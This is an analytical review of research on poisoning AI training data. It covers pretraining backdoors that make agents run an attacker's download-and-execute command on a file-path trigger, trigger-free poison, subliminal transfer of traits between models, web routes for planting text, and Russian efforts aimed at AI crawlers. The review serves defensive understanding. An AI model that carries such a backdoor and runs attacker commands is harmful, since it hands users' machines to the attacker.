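An agent is a model that can act on a computer, for example by running commands or editing files, as well as write replies. A backdoor in an agent could do much more damage than one that makes a model produce gibberish. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (October 2026), Hu, Hu and colleagues from Anthropic, its fellowship programme and several universities tested whether poisoning only the pretraining data could create a backdoor in an agent.

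The team trained models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters from scratch, using the design of Alibaba's Qwen3. Each was trained on 100 billion tokens from FineWeb, a filtered web dataset. The planted behaviour was to output a command that downloads a script from the attacker's server and runs it. The attacker could change the script at any time, so a single planted command would allow whatever attack he later chose.

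Post-training used no poisoned data and was closer to current practice than in the earlier experiments. The models went through supervised fine-tuning, DPO and then reinforcement learning on command-line tasks, which turned them into working agents.

Hu and colleagues compared two triggers. One was a rare string of characters that the attacker would have to place where the agent would read it, such as on a web page. The other was any file path containing a particular company's name (Anthropic), which the attacker doesn't need to place because the victim's own computer supplies it.

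They also compared two kinds of poisoned document. Demonstrations were mock conversations in which an assistant responded to the trigger with the command, while declarations were ordinary-looking technical texts that stated the connection between trigger and command as fact. The researchers had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write both kinds across 20 technical fields, with 500 topics in each, so that the wording varied widely.

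Declarations worked far better. The table shows their results with 0.1% of tokens poisoned, after all post-training. Each figure is the share of roughly 1,000 test prompts on which the agent produced the attacker's command at least once in 32 attempts.

| Model size (parameters) | File-path trigger | Rare-string trigger |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 13.1% | 2.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 4.0% |
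| 4 billion | 92.7% | 10.5% |

With demonstrations, the 4-billion-parameter model scored only 3.2% and 0.0%. The team's explanation is that clean post-training overwrites a habit of replying in a certain way more easily than a piece of supposed knowledge. Post-training taught the models to use a command line but included nothing to correct what they had learned about those file paths.

The 92.7% figure measures how often the agent produced the command at least once in 32 attempts, not how often it did so on a single attempt. An agent that produced the command on just 8% of attempts at every prompt would score about 93% (1 − 0.92³²). The true rate per attempt could be far higher than 8%, but this figure alone doesn't show that it is. Hu and colleagues defend the measure by arguing that a deployed agent encounters the trigger many times and the attacker needs only one success. That is fair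 for an agent with thousands of users, but less so for one that a single office uses occasionally.

Models trained without poison never produced the command. Poisoned models produced it in at most 0.06% of samples without the trigger, and they scored as well as clean models on ordinary tests. File paths that had never appeared in the poisoned data worked as well as those that had, so the models had learned the general pattern.

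An attacker would need far more text than in Souly's experiment. At the lowest rate the team tried, 0.0005% of tokens, the poison came to 2,500 documents of about 200 tokens each. At that length, the 0.1% runs used around 500,000 documents. The team tested rates below 0.1% only with the rare string on the largest model, in single runs. After all the post-training, the success rate was 20.0% with 0.1% of tokens poisoned, 0.8% with 0.01%, and 1.4% with 0.0005%. The last two rates amount to about eight and 14 successes on 1,000 prompts. Less poison can hardly have worked better, so the difference between them is mostly noise from single runs. Because every model read 100 billion tokens, these runs can't show whether the number of poisoned documents or their percentage of the training data matters for this kind of backdoor.

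Attack success rose with model size in every configuration. The team expects frontier models to be at least as vulnerable, but that is a long extrapolation from 4 billion parameters. The training also lacked a midtraining stage like Olmo 3's, and nobody knows how effective this kind of poison would be in one.

The file-path trigger is the finding most relevant to a state attacker. Poisoned data on the public web normally reaches every developer who trains on it, but this backdoor would activate only on machines whose folder names include the target's name. An intelligence service could aim at one ministry or arms manufacturer without knowing which model the target would use. But the name would have to appear in the folders where the target's AI agents work.

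Hu and colleagues think that data filters would struggle to catch declarations because declarations read like ordinary technical writing. This seems too pessimistic for the runs that worked well. A developer could search for the same download command and web address repeated across half a million documents. A few thousand documents would be harder to spot, but with that many the attack barely worked with the rare string, and the team didn't test it with file paths.

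In a laboratory experiment, text planted in pretraining data led a small agent to issue a harmful command after a full course of clean training. The researchers mixed the documents directly into the dataset instead of planting them on the web, but they cite follow-up work that got poisoned text through realistic web-crawl pipelines.

### Poison that doesn't contain the trigger

In all these experiments, a developer who knew the trigger could have found the poison by searching the training data for that trigger. Bouaziz, Usunier and colleagues (2025) showed in *Winter Soldier* that this isn't always possible. They taught models a secret response to a secret prompt, although neither appeared in the training data. They intended the method for dataset owners, who could plant such a secret and later check whether somebody had trained a model on their data without permission.

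Each text a model trains on shifts its weights slightly in some direction. The researchers calculated the shift that training on the secret prompt and response would cause, then used their own model to search for other texts that would shift the weights in the same direction. Training on enough of these texts moves a model's weights towards what they would have been if it had trained on the secret prompt and response themselves.

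The experiments used models of 135 million, 360 million and 1.4 billion parameters, with less than 0.005% of training tokens poisoned. The largest model trained on 10 billion tokens, so fewer than 500,000 were poisoned. The probability that a clean model would have matched the secrets as well by luck was about 10⁻⁵⁵. The test checked whether each secret token was among the model's most likely predictions, up to the top 20 out of a vocabulary of about 49,000. A top-20 match happens by chance about once in 2,500 tries, so a few matches in a row make the probability extremely small. The result is excellent evidence that the model was trained on the poisoned data, but weaker evidence of how reliably an attacker could control it.

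Larger models were more sensitive, and poison made with one size of model worked on the others. But Bouaziz and colleagues assumed that the attacker knows the target's tokenizer, the component that splits text into tokens, and has the computing power to train a similar model. A state could probably meet both conditions for an open model. A bigger weakness is that the poison consists of jumbled words, and an off-the-shelf quality classifier flagged all of it. The secrets were random strings of tokens, and the team didn't test whether they survived post-training. For now, the experiment mainly shows that a dataset isn't necessarily safe just because a search finds no trigger in it.

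### Traits hidden in model-written data

Developers increasingly train models on text written by other models, and this text can carry influence that no reader would notice. In *Subliminal Learning*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) made a teacher model prefer owls, then had it write sequences of numbers. A student model trained on those numbers also came to prefer owls. Misaligned behaviour could pass between models in the same way, through data that looked harmless. *Nature* published the peer-reviewed paper in April 2026, according to Nature Asia's *LLM traits can leak into other models through hidden signals in data* (2026).

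The teacher model's preference slightly changes which numbers it picks, and a student model that learns to copy those choices also acquires the preference. The numbers contain no hidden message that a person could decode. The preference transfers only when both models start from the same base model.

Later work has confirmed the effect but also found it fragile. *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models* (2026) repeated the animal-preference experiment with Qwen2.5-7B, an open Alibaba model, and got the same general result. Some effects were slightly larger than in the original, including those for eagles and pandas, and the model's baseline preference for dragons was higher.

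*Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) attributes the effect to training the students with LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that saves compute by freezing the original weights W₀ and training a small adapter. The adapted weights are W₀ + (α/r)BA, where B and A are two thin matrices, α controls the strength of the change, and the rank r limits how complicated the change can be. Nief and colleagues found that transmission was weak at very low ranks, then rose to a peak and fell as the rank increased. It disappeared when they fine-tuned all the weights. They found the effect in Qwen and in Google's Gemma 3, but not in Llama 3.1.

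The effect also depended on the system prompt, the standing instruction that a model reads before each conversation. Qwen named wolves as its favourite animal 8.9% of the time before training. A student trained at rank 32 on numbers from a teacher that favoured wolves did so 50.4% of the time with the system prompt used in training, but 12.9% of the time with no system prompt.

This doesn't fully refute the original finding. Cloud's team got its most reliable results from OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, which it could fine-tune only through OpenAI's service. Nief and colleagues acknowledge that OpenAI doesn't disclose how that service trains models, so they couldn't check their explanation on it. Other recent studies of the effect, including *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) and *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026), also train students with LoRA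 on 10,000 examples each. Replications with that setup can't show whether the effect persists under full fine-tuning.

The need for a shared base model limits a state's use of this method. Even if Alibaba trained Qwen on Claude's answers, Qwen probably didn't pick up hidden traits from them, because Qwen and Claude have different base models. A developer is more exposed if it fine-tunes a public model on data that a supplier generated with another copy of the same model. Even then, the supplier would have to hope that the developer used a suitable LoRA rank and kept the same system prompt after release.

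## Can an outsider get text into a training set through the open web?

In most of the laboratory experiments, researchers mixed the poisoned text into the training data themselves. An outsider has to put text on the web, wait for a crawler to copy it and hope that the developer's filters keep it. Two research teams have estimated how often this would work. Neither poisoned a real dataset, but both concluded that an outsider with modest resources could do it. It is less certain that the text would still influence a model after post-training.

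### Buying lapsed domains

*Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) examines image datasets that exist only as lists. LAION-400M, for example, lists about 408 million captions with the web addresses of the matching pictures, and users download the pictures from the original websites. Some of those websites' domain names later expire, and anyone can then buy one and put a different picture at the old address. The list will still pair that picture with the old caption.

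By a 2023 estimate, an attacker could buy control of 0.01% of LAION-400M, or about 41,000 pictures, for $60 a year, and at least 0.05% for $1,000. New datasets were vulnerable too. COYO-700M took almost a year to collect, and by its release day enough domains had lapsed for an attacker to buy control of 0.1% of its pictures for under $1,000.

The researchers bought six lapsed domains from each of ten datasets, logged the requests they received, and answered with an error message. They counted more than 800 downloads that they could have poisoned. On their own copy of LAION-400M, they took 1,000 pictures whose captions contained a word such as "apple" and replaced them all with the same unrelated picture, to teach an image model that it showed an apple. They did this for ten words, and it worked for 60% of them. Each set of 1,000 replacements made up only 0.00025% of the dataset.

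Carlini's team also checked whether anyone had already done this. In a smaller dataset for which the team had the original pictures, one domain had changed both its owner and its pictures, and the new owner was serving advertisements. The team found no suspicious domains in LAION-400M, but it examined only a few thousand of the roughly four million domains that hosted at least one changed picture.

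Six of the datasets now come with a checksum for every picture, and the most popular download tool can reject pictures that don't match. But website owners resize and re-encode pictures for innocent reasons, and those pictures fail the check too. In the dataset with known originals, 2.9 million pictures were still online in 2023 but only 1.1 million were unchanged, so a strict check would have rejected about 60% of them. LAION-400M's maintainers made the check optional, and three datasets published after the team's warning had no checksums.

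The paper's peer reviewers objected that the attack works only where standard integrity checks are missing. The team replied that every large dataset of the past decade lacked them. Both points seem fair, since the checks are an old remedy and developers have a reason not to use them.

Text archives like Common Crawl are less exposed to this attack because they store the page itself, so the buyer of a lapsed domain can affect only future crawls. But the archives have no trusted original to check a page against. A state has other options that Carlini's team mentions but didn't study, such as coercing a website's owner or altering unencrypted traffic on its way to the downloader.

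### Timing edits to Wikipedia's snapshots

AI developers normally train on snapshots of Wikipedia rather than the live site. The Wikimedia Foundation, the nonprofit that hosts Wikipedia, publishes these complete copies on a schedule. Volunteers undo most vandalism within minutes, but if an attacker changes an article just before the software copies it, the false text stays in the snapshot even after an editor removes it from the site.

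When Carlini and colleagues studied the process in 2022, the software copied articles in a fixed order at a steady pace, so they could predict to within about an hour when it would reach a given article. Roughly 32% of reversals took longer than that. They estimated that an attacker could have got false text into 6.5% of the English articles in a snapshot. They made no edits to test this, and they acknowledge that account blocks and limits on editing would probably keep a real attack well below 6.5%. However, a state that wanted to insert false text about one disputed island would need to change only a handful of articles.

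The team suggested copying articles in random order, or holding each snapshot back and applying trusted editors' corrections before release. It estimated that editors catch about 50% of bad edits within five minutes and 90% within a day.

Wikimedia has since changed its snapshots, though its public tickets don't mention the attack. Wikimedia Foundation's *Publish Dumps 2 to dumps.wikimedia.org and provide only monthly dumps* (2026) records a decision to publish them once a month instead of twice, which halves an attacker's opportunities. Wikimedia also released a new export that draws on a table in a data lake instead of the old copying process, according to its *Production-level file export (aka dump) of MW Content in XML*. But the old system still produces the file with the current text of the articles, which is the natural choice for training a language model.

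### Posting comments on other people's pages

Wikipedia supplied over 75% of the words used to train BERT, a Google language model from 2018, but only 0.067% of the documents in Dolma 3, the pool of text behind Olmo 3. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) therefore examines whether an attacker could get text into training data through the rest of the web by posting comments under articles and blog posts. The researchers are from the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI, which built Olmo 3. They assume that the attacker doesn't own the pages, doesn't know which ones a crawler will visit and has no access to the developer's systems.

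The researchers split the problem into three probabilities:

Chance of inclusion = chance that a page accepts comments × chance that the comment is captured × chance that it survives filtering

Researchers searched 181,857 pages from a late-2025 Common Crawl archive for signs of a comment system and found them on 3.4% of the pages. In saved copies of those pages, they replaced the real comments with planted questions and answers averaging 37.5 words. The software that extracts text from a page's code kept 71.9% of the planted comments. The researchers then applied three filters from Olmo 3. Simple rules on things like length and repetition let through 28.8% of the pages, a test for English kept 40.4% of those, and a quality classifier kept 47.1% of the remainder. Together, the three filters let through 5.5% of the pages.

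- Chance of inclusion: 0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013, or 0.13%
- Pages to attempt for 250 poisoned documents: 250 ÷ 0.0013 ≈ 190,000

The paper's introduction gives the chance of success as 0.15% per attempt, so getting 250 documents into a training set would take about 167,000 attempts. The target of 250 comes from Souly's experiment with gibberish backdoors.

The estimate of 190,000 attempts could be far off in either direction. It assumes the attacker tries pages at random, so about 97% of attempts fail because the page has no comment system. An attacker who skipped those pages would need only about 6,300 attempts.

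But a page with a comment system might not accept a stranger's comment. In a separate count of 372,883 such pages, Graf and colleagues found that 84,429, or 23%, let people post without an account. If the attacker could use only those pages, the number of random attempts would rise to about 820,000. Moderators and spam filters would also block some comments, and a crawler would have to visit while the comment was still up. The team couldn't measure these losses because it posted only on its own test copies of common website software, not on live websites.

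Even 250 successful comments might not plant a backdoor the way Souly's 250 documents did. Those documents totaled 420,000 tokens. A 37.5-word comment adds about 50 tokens to a page of somebody else's writing, so 250 comments would add roughly 12,500. Neither experiment shows whether so little text would be enough.

Graf's team points out that 0.13% of Common Crawl's documents is more than Wikipedia's whole share of Dolma 3. The comparison overstates the attack, because an attacker would have to try every page in the archive to reach 0.13%. For the August 2026 crawl, that would mean posting on about 73 million pages.

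The filters did little to separate planted comments from real ones. About 7.2% of real comments survived filtering, compared with 5.5% of planted ones, a difference the researchers don't consider significant. The filters probably had little effect because they evaluate the whole page, most of which the attacker didn't write. This may also explain why having a language model repeatedly reword comments using feedback from the filters didn't help much.

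An attacker who owns a website can publish text on it directly, without using the comment section. *Anti-AI in the Wild* (2026) describes some website operators who already feed junk to AI crawlers on purpose. One of their tools, Nepenthes, traps crawlers in pages of text from a Markov chain, a simple program that picks each word based on which words tended to follow the previous ones in some sample text. A state might still prefer comments, because they appear on many unrelated sites and are harder to block as a group.

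### Advertisements and machine rewriting

Graf's team found that online advertisements don't work as a way into training data, although they also let outsiders put text on pages they don't own and a government could easily afford them. The team examined more than a million advertising slots in the Common Crawl archive and found no text advertisements. Almost 93% of the slots were empty placeholders, because the advertisement appears only when a browser runs the page's code, and Common Crawl's crawler doesn't run it.

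The researchers then reloaded 10,000 pages in a real browser. This time most slots filled, but about three-quarters of them held a sealed frame whose contents the surrounding page can't read. Only 5.6% contained readable text, and advertisers had written none of it. The text was Google's automatic topic suggestions and stray bits of code. The team left out sponsored articles and advertisements that a publisher places itself. A sponsored article is ordinary text on the publisher's page, so a crawler could presumably copy it.

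Some developers use a language model to rewrite web text in cleaner prose before training on it, which may also hinder an attacker whose poison gets through. To test this, Graf's team planted four kinds of poison, modelled on Zhang's four attacks, in at least 250 documents each and had OpenAI's GPT-4o mini rewrite the documents.

| Poison | What the team looked for after rewriting | Documents in which it survived |
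|---|---|---|
| Gibberish after a trigger | Trigger and gibberish | 1.2% |
| Repeating earlier text after a trigger | The repeated text | 1.0% |
| Harmful answers after a trigger | The trigger | 6.7% |
| Claim that one company is better than another | The claim | 65.3% |

The harmful answers survived in 70.0% of documents, but they would hardly work as a backdoor without the trigger. Rewriting therefore protects well against odd strings of characters but poorly against opinions in fluent prose. Graf's team didn't test a trigger made of ordinary words, like the company name in Hu's file paths. A name might survive much better, since tidying a paragraph doesn't require removing it. Rewriting also helps only if the developer doesn't train on the original pages too.

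### What the planted text did to the models

Graf and colleagues then tested whether text of this kind would change a model trained on it. They pretrained models of 65 million, 150 million, 260 million, 709 million and 1.3 billion parameters on about 40 tokens per parameter. They poisoned 0.1%, 0.01% or 0.001% of the tokens with short texts that favoured one company over a rival, such as Boeing over Airbus.

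The experiment used three pairs of rival companies. For each pair, the researchers trained the models on 40 texts and tested them on 20 others. They checked whether the model gave a higher probability to the answer that favoured the attacker's company than to the same answer with the names swapped. A model with no preference would score about 50%, and the clean models scored between 51% and 57%.

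After pretraining alone, the models shifted by 19 to 21 points towards the attacker's choice at the highest poison rate. At the lowest rate, the shift ranged from 3 points in the smallest model to 11 in the largest. Fine-tuning on clean chat and safety data then removed most of the effect, especially in the larger models. At the highest poison rate, the smallest model kept about 40% of its shift (7.4 points out of 18.6) and the largest kept 14% (2.6 out of 19.0). With 20 test questions for each pair of rivals, a remaining difference of two or three points could easily be noise.

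In these runs the poison looked like chat transcripts, which a developer could easily filter out. The team also tried text without labels, so that it read like an ordinary comment. This best-disguised poison shifted the base models almost as much as before, but its effect was the least durable in the larger models. After fine-tuning, the largest model showed no effect (−0.3 points).

This seems to conflict with Zhang's experiment, in which planted preferences survived fine-tuning and preference tuning in models of up to 7 billion parameters. Graf's team took its three pairs of rivals from that experiment, so the choice of pairs doesn't explain the difference. The two teams used different fine-tuning data, which might explain it.

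The percentages also don't show that larger base models received more poisoned text at the same poison rate, because they trained on more text. The table converts the rates into approximate token counts for two of the models.

| Model size (parameters) | Poison rate (tokens) | Poisoned tokens | Shift in base model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 65 million | 0.01% | 260,000 | 9.5 points |
| 709 million | 0.001% | 284,000 | 11.1 points |
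| 65 million | 0.1% | 2.6 million | 18.6 points |
| 709 million | 0.01% | 2.8 million | 17.6 points |

At a tenth of the poison rate, the larger model shifted about as far as the smaller one, and the number of poisoned tokens was nearly the same for both. This resembles Souly's result and is some evidence that an attacker doesn't need a fixed share of the data to change a preference. But the experiment wasn't designed to separate the effect of the number of poisoned tokens from the effect of their share. It also covered only three pairs of rivals, and training sets far smaller than a commercial developer's.

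Combining the two halves of Graf's paper gives an estimate of the effort required. At 50 tokens a comment, 284,000 tokens of poison is about 5,700 comments. Getting that many included would take more than four million random attempts at an inclusion rate of 0.13%. That much poison shifted the 709-million-parameter model by 11.1 points, and fine-tuning cut the shift to 1.5.

These weak results after fine-tuning are consistent with the 250-document finding, because Souly's team planted a triggered behaviour and Graf's team planted a broad preference. Clean training data rarely contains a rare trigger, but fine-tuning covers ordinary questions, and a preference between two aircraft makers affects the answers to those. Souly's team also did not test whether its gibberish backdoor survives fine-tuning.

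A state that planted odd-looking triggers would therefore lose most of them to machine rewriting. Planted opinions survive rewriting, but fine-tuning seems to wear them away.

### Smaller languages and published recipes

The same number of planted pages makes up a larger share of the text in a language with few web pages. In a hypothetical archive with a billion pages in English and a million in a smaller language, ten thousand planted pages would be 0.001% of the English pages but 1% of the others. Graf's team expects smaller languages to be easier to saturate for this reason, but it didn't test this, and its pipeline discarded pages that weren't in English. A large multilingual model could be the worst case, because large models learn more from each example and this one would have been trained on little clean text in the smaller language.

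The best measurements come from Wikipedia. Carlini and colleagues repeated their snapshot analysis on 35 other language editions and found 22 of them easier to poison than the English one. The share of articles an attacker could reach ranged from 0.95% to 25.3%, with a median of 8.2%. Smaller editions take less time to copy and change less between snapshots, so the timing is easier to predict. Some small editions, including Slovak and Slovenian, had very low estimates because they have too few edits for the method to work well, so they aren't necessarily safer.

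Developers also rely more on Wikipedia in these languages, and may be reluctant to filter harshly, because there is less other text to choose from. Google trained multilingual BERT entirely on Wikipedia, in 104 languages.

Researchers have paid little attention to model security in languages other than English. English appeared in 97% of the 80 papers on language-model security and related topics sampled in *NLP Security and Ethics, in the Wild* (2025). The paper also cites early evidence that multilingual models are more vulnerable to backdoors than English-only ones. *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025), a survey, describes attacks in which poisoned text in a language with little training data affects a model's output in other languages. A state may therefore be able to plant text in a language few moderators can read and still influence answers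 in English.

Publishing a data recipe can also help attackers. Anyone can download Olmo 3's filters and check whether a text would pass before posting it. The rewording test suggests that this helps little with comments, but it could be more useful to someone who controls whole pages. An attacker could also try to get pages into the top quality band, which Olmo 3's builders repeated up to seven times. Closed developers don't give attackers this help, but they collect text from the same web, and Graf's team could measure Olmo 3's exposure only because its builders had published the filters.

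## Is Russia writing for AI crawlers, and has it worked?

Researchers suspect that Russian propagandists are running networks of websites for AI crawlers to copy. A leaked planning file from a Kremlin contractor lists "training" AI platforms among its monthly targets. Common Crawl has archived tens of thousands of the suspect pages, and some chatbots have cited pages from the same network. There is no good evidence yet that the pages have changed what a model learned in training.

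It takes separate evidence to show that a government is writing for AI models, that its text is in their training data, and that the text affects their answers. A government can write for AI models and fail to reach them, and an ordinary propaganda article can end up in a training set without anyone planning it. When a chatbot links to a page, it has usually retrieved that page while answering, so the link is weak evidence of what the model learned in training.

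### The Pravda network

The Pravda network is a large group of websites that copy and translate material from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin Telegram channels. Viginum, the French government agency that monitors foreign digital interference, exposed it in February 2024 under the name Portal Kombat. A year later, the American Sunlight Project, a US non-profit, named the network's suspected tactic "LLM grooming". The term covers publishing in bulk so that language models either learn from the material in training or cite it through retrieval, and using one term for both has caused a good deal of confusion.

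Estimates of the network's daily output differ by a factor of about 65. In February 2025 the American Sunlight Project put it at over 10,000 articles, or more than 3.6 million a year (apparently the daily rate multiplied by 365), according to The Daily Declaration (2025), an Australian website. The same article lists at least 150 domains in 46 languages, aimed at 49 countries. In November 2025 the University of Technology Sydney (UTS, 2025) quoted a count of about 182 domains across 74 countries, but only around 155 stories a day. The smaller output figure may count distinct stories and the larger one every translated copy, but this is a guess. It would require about 65 versions of each story, which is possible for a network this size.

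The American Sunlight Project concluded that the network's main goal was probably to manipulate AI systems rather than to reach human readers (Meduza, *Russian disinformation network flooded training data to manipulate Western AI chatbots*, 2025). Publishing thousands of translated articles a day seems a strange way to win readers, but a contractor paid by the article would also do it, as would someone who only wanted to rank well in web searches. *Exposing Pravda* (Châtelet, 2025) examines the network's use of Wikipedia as well as chatbots. Links from Wikipedia don't establish that AI systems were the main target, because they might also help a site with human readers and search engines.

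John Dougan, a former Florida deputy sheriff who now makes propaganda in Moscow, has said that his websites were designed to train AI models and had already "infected approximately 35 per cent of all worldwide artificial intelligence", according to Australian reporting that UTS cites. The percentage has no clear meaning. The statement, which concerns only his own sites, is decent evidence of what he wants but poor evidence that he has achieved it.

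### The Social Design Agency's plans

Better evidence of intent comes from another organisation, the Social Design Agency (SDA), a Moscow public-relations firm that the US, UK and EU have sanctioned for its influence campaigns. In 2024 the US Justice Department released an affidavit in which an FBI agent said the firm was under the "direction and control" of Russia's presidential administration, as Laine, Vunš and Lozovsky recount in *Leaked Russian Docs Reveal ‘Cognitive Strikes’ on the West* (2026).

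In spring 2026, some of the firm's internal files leaked. They came from a communications platform that SDA and Kremlin employees shared, according to RFE/RL's *Kremlin-Backed Disinformation Unit Tied To Zelenskyy Dubai Apartment Hoax*. The Armenian outlet Fact Investigation Platform reported on some of them first, and armenia.co.il's *Kremlin հybrid campaigns against Armenia and European countries* says the most likely source was a hack. Bloomberg then reviewed 73 files, dated May 2023 to April 2026, for a June report by Baker and Bengani (2026), *Russia's wiki warfare tries to distort reality, documents show*.

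Hacked files can include forgeries, and most of these had no SDA logo. European officials and researchers told Bloomberg they believed the files were genuine because the content and style resembled SDA documents disclosed in 2024. Bloomberg's own check is more convincing. Screenshots of the operation's publishing software showed 42 websites, and Bloomberg used historical internet records to confirm that all 42 had existed. A single Russian internet address, which also appears in the leaked files, hosted almost all of them.

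The files also link the work to the Kremlin. In the chats, a user whom a leaked spreadsheet identifies as Sofia Zakharova, an official in the presidential administration, discusses funding and approvals. In July 2024 she wrote that she was waiting for the go-ahead from "SVK", the initials of Sergei Kiriyenko, the administration's first deputy chief of staff. She didn't specify what he had to approve, and the message predates the AI plans by about a year and a half. Laine and colleagues add that many files have no clear author, so a given plan could have come from the firm, the administration or somebody else.

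The plans for chatbots are in a file called "Projects 2026". Khodorkovsky blog's *Projects 2026* provides an English translation, published on the website of an exiled opponent of the Kremlin. The file lists eight projects, including a fake think tank, systems for tracking Western opinion leaders, and two "self-populating knowledge bases" for Germany and Armenia. The knowledge bases are essentially copies of Wikipedia into which editors insert pro-Kremlin material. The German one already held over 200,000 pages and the Armenian one over 50,000. Both had the same monthly targets:

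- Edit 100 articles and make 100 graphics for them
- Promote the edited articles in search engines 200 times
- "Train" six AI platforms on the edited articles, with a target of 500

It isn't clear what the 500 refers to. Baker and Bengani describe the goal as training six platforms a month. Editors were due to change only 100 articles a month, so 500 is probably a count of some repeated action, such as giving an article to a chatbot and asking about it. An outsider can't retrain a commercial model that way unless its developer later uses customers' conversations as training data. The SDA's staff may have used "training" loosely or misunderstood how the models work. Either way, the target is direct evidence that they wanted to influence chatbots' answers.

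The figure of 200,000 pages overstates the threat, because at 100 edits a month the staff would alter only 1,200 articles in a year, or 0.6% of the German collection. Most of the rest would presumably be ordinary Wikipedia text that makes the site look real. That copied text could work against the plan in training, because developers delete near-duplicates, which include lightly edited copies of Wikipedia articles. A search engine might still show the copies, so the plan seems more likely to work through retrieval than through training.

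The Armenian project was meant to influence the country's election on 7 June 2026. Its proposal, dated 14 April in the metadata, set a target of 5,000 visitors a day within three months and called for hosting in Turkey to conceal the Russian connection. Bloomberg found three Russian-language, Wikipedia-style sites about Armenia that were registered in January, one of them hosted by a company with an office in Turkey. Their internet provider suspended all three sites two days after the election. Prime Minister Nikol Pashinyan, the target of the campaign, won decisively. Nobody has shown that a chatbot used the sites.

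Jacob Rogers, a lawyer at the Wikimedia Foundation, told Bloomberg that copies of Wikipedia rarely last because they lack the editors to stay up to date. This is a good reason to doubt that the sites would attract readers, but it matters less for crawlers, which copy pages whether or not they are current.

The SDA has a motive to exaggerate, because its files are partly reports to the people who fund it. In one internal report, it claimed 86 million views for a false story that Ukraine's president had bought his mother two flats in Dubai. After an operation in which agents left severed pig heads outside mosques and cultural centres in and around Paris, the SDA ended its internal report on the operation with a long list of news articles and boasted of the coverage. It could use Western headlines about infected chatbots in the same way.

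The leak shows that one Kremlin contractor planned to influence AI systems, which makes it more plausible that others did too. But none of the eight projects is the Pravda network, so the leak does not prove what the Pravda sites are for.

### What Common Crawl has archived

*Pravda in the pipeline*, published in April 2026 by the Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab (DFRLab), is the most direct attempt to find this material in training data. The researchers compared Common Crawl's public index with a database of Pravda articles that the research group CheckFirst maintains with DFRLab's help. They also used the English-language Pravda site's sitemap, a file that lists the site's pages for crawlers.

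The whole Common Crawl archive contained 37 pages from the English-language Pravda site in November 2024 and roughly 40,000 a year later. The site itself was growing even faster than its archived share. DFRLab attributes the increase partly to the way the site is set up for crawlers, including its sitemaps, and suspects that Common Crawl's software had also begun to rank the domain as more valuable. Sitemaps are normal on news sites, so their use doesn't show what the publishers intended.

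Even if all forty thousand pages had been in one crawl the size of August 2026's, they would have made up only about 0.0019% of its pages. Their share of the pages about a particular Russian claim could be far higher, especially in a language with little other coverage. DFRLab predicts that this concentration will "almost certainly skew" future models' answers on subjects that matter to Russian foreign policy. That prediction goes beyond the evidence, because the pages were counted before any developer filtered them, and nobody has measured how many Pravda pages typical filters let through.

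DFRLab also cites the finding that 250 documents can compromise a large model, but that result was for a backdoor that makes the model output gibberish, not a false claim that many accurate pages contradict. DFRLab's statement that only complete retraining can remove poison also seems too strong, since ordinary fine-tuning removed most of the planted preferences in Graf's experiment, at least in small models.

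To find out whether a real model had been trained on archived propaganda, the researchers tested Llama 3.1 405B Base, a large open-weight model from Meta. A base model hasn't been through post-training, so it continues whatever text it receives. The researchers gave the model the opening sentence of a known article. If it produced the rest word for word, it had almost certainly been trained on that text.

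| Material | In Common Crawl | Did the model reproduce it? |
|---|---|---|
| English-language Pravda site | About 40,000 pages by November 2025 | Not tested, as most pages are newer than the model's data |
| January 2023 article by RT, Russia's state broadcaster | At least 17 captures in 2023 | Almost word for word |
| Reliable Russian News, a site from Russia's Doppelgänger campaign | Nearly 10,000 pages in 2023 | No |

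The RT article repeated a false Kremlin story about American biological weapons laboratories in Ukraine. The test is good evidence that Russian state propaganda has entered the training data of a major model, but it doesn't show that anyone wrote the article for that purpose. RT is a well-known outlet that many websites link to, and it published the piece less than two months after ChatGPT's release. The model may also have learned the text from websites that had copied it.

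A model that can recite an article may also reject its claims when asked about them, just as it can complete a famous conspiracy theory from its first line and still tell a user that the theory is false. DFRLab didn't ask Llama whether the laboratories existed, so its test doesn't show how Llama would answer.

Large models memorise only a small part of their training data, so Meta might have trained on some of the 10,000 pages without its model being able to recite them. The failure with Reliable Russian News therefore doesn't prove DFRLab's conclusion that a page can be in Common Crawl without entering a model's training data, although that conclusion is true in general. DFRLab also checked a Chinese influence network and found that most of its archived pages were empty, because the text loads only when a browser runs the page's code.

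Llama 3.1's training data ends in December 2023, before Common Crawl had captured much of the Pravda network. The same test on a large base model trained on data from 2025 would be far more informative.

### Four tests of chatbots' answers

NewsGuard, a US company that rates the reliability of news sites, produced the best-known figure for how often chatbots repeat Russian false claims. Sadeghi and Blachez (2025), in *A well-funded Moscow-based global ‘news’ network has infected Western artificial intelligence tools*, tested ten leading chatbots on 15 false claims that the Pravda network had spread. The chatbots repeated the claims in 33% of their answers.

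Many readers took this as proof that the network had poisoned the models' training. Meduza's headline said the network had "flooded training data", but the passage the article quotes from NewsGuard's report is about "retrieved data".

Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025) got a very different result in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, published in the *Harvard Kennedy School Misinformation Review*. In April 2025, about a month after NewsGuard's report, they put 13 questions to ChatGPT-4o, Copilot, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok-2. They ran four separate sessions of each chatbot in Manchester and four in Bern, and collected 416 answers. Only 21 answers (5%) confirmed a false claim, and 14 of those came from Gemini.

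Thirty-four answers, or 8%, linked to Pravda sites, but only four used the links to support a false claim. Of the other 30, about two-thirds warned that the claims were unverified or connected them with known disinformation. The remaining third misleadingly presented the Pravda propaganda as one side of "conflicting reports".

The 8% average covers a large difference between products. ChatGPT and Gemini never linked to Pravda, and Grok did so in six of its 104 answers. That leaves 28 of 104, or 27%, for Microsoft's Copilot. Microsoft built Copilot on OpenAI's models, so if Pravda's influence came mainly through training, ChatGPT should have shown signs of it too. The difference more likely comes from the search engines the two products use or the sites they block. This comparison is the study's best evidence that the citations came from retrieval.

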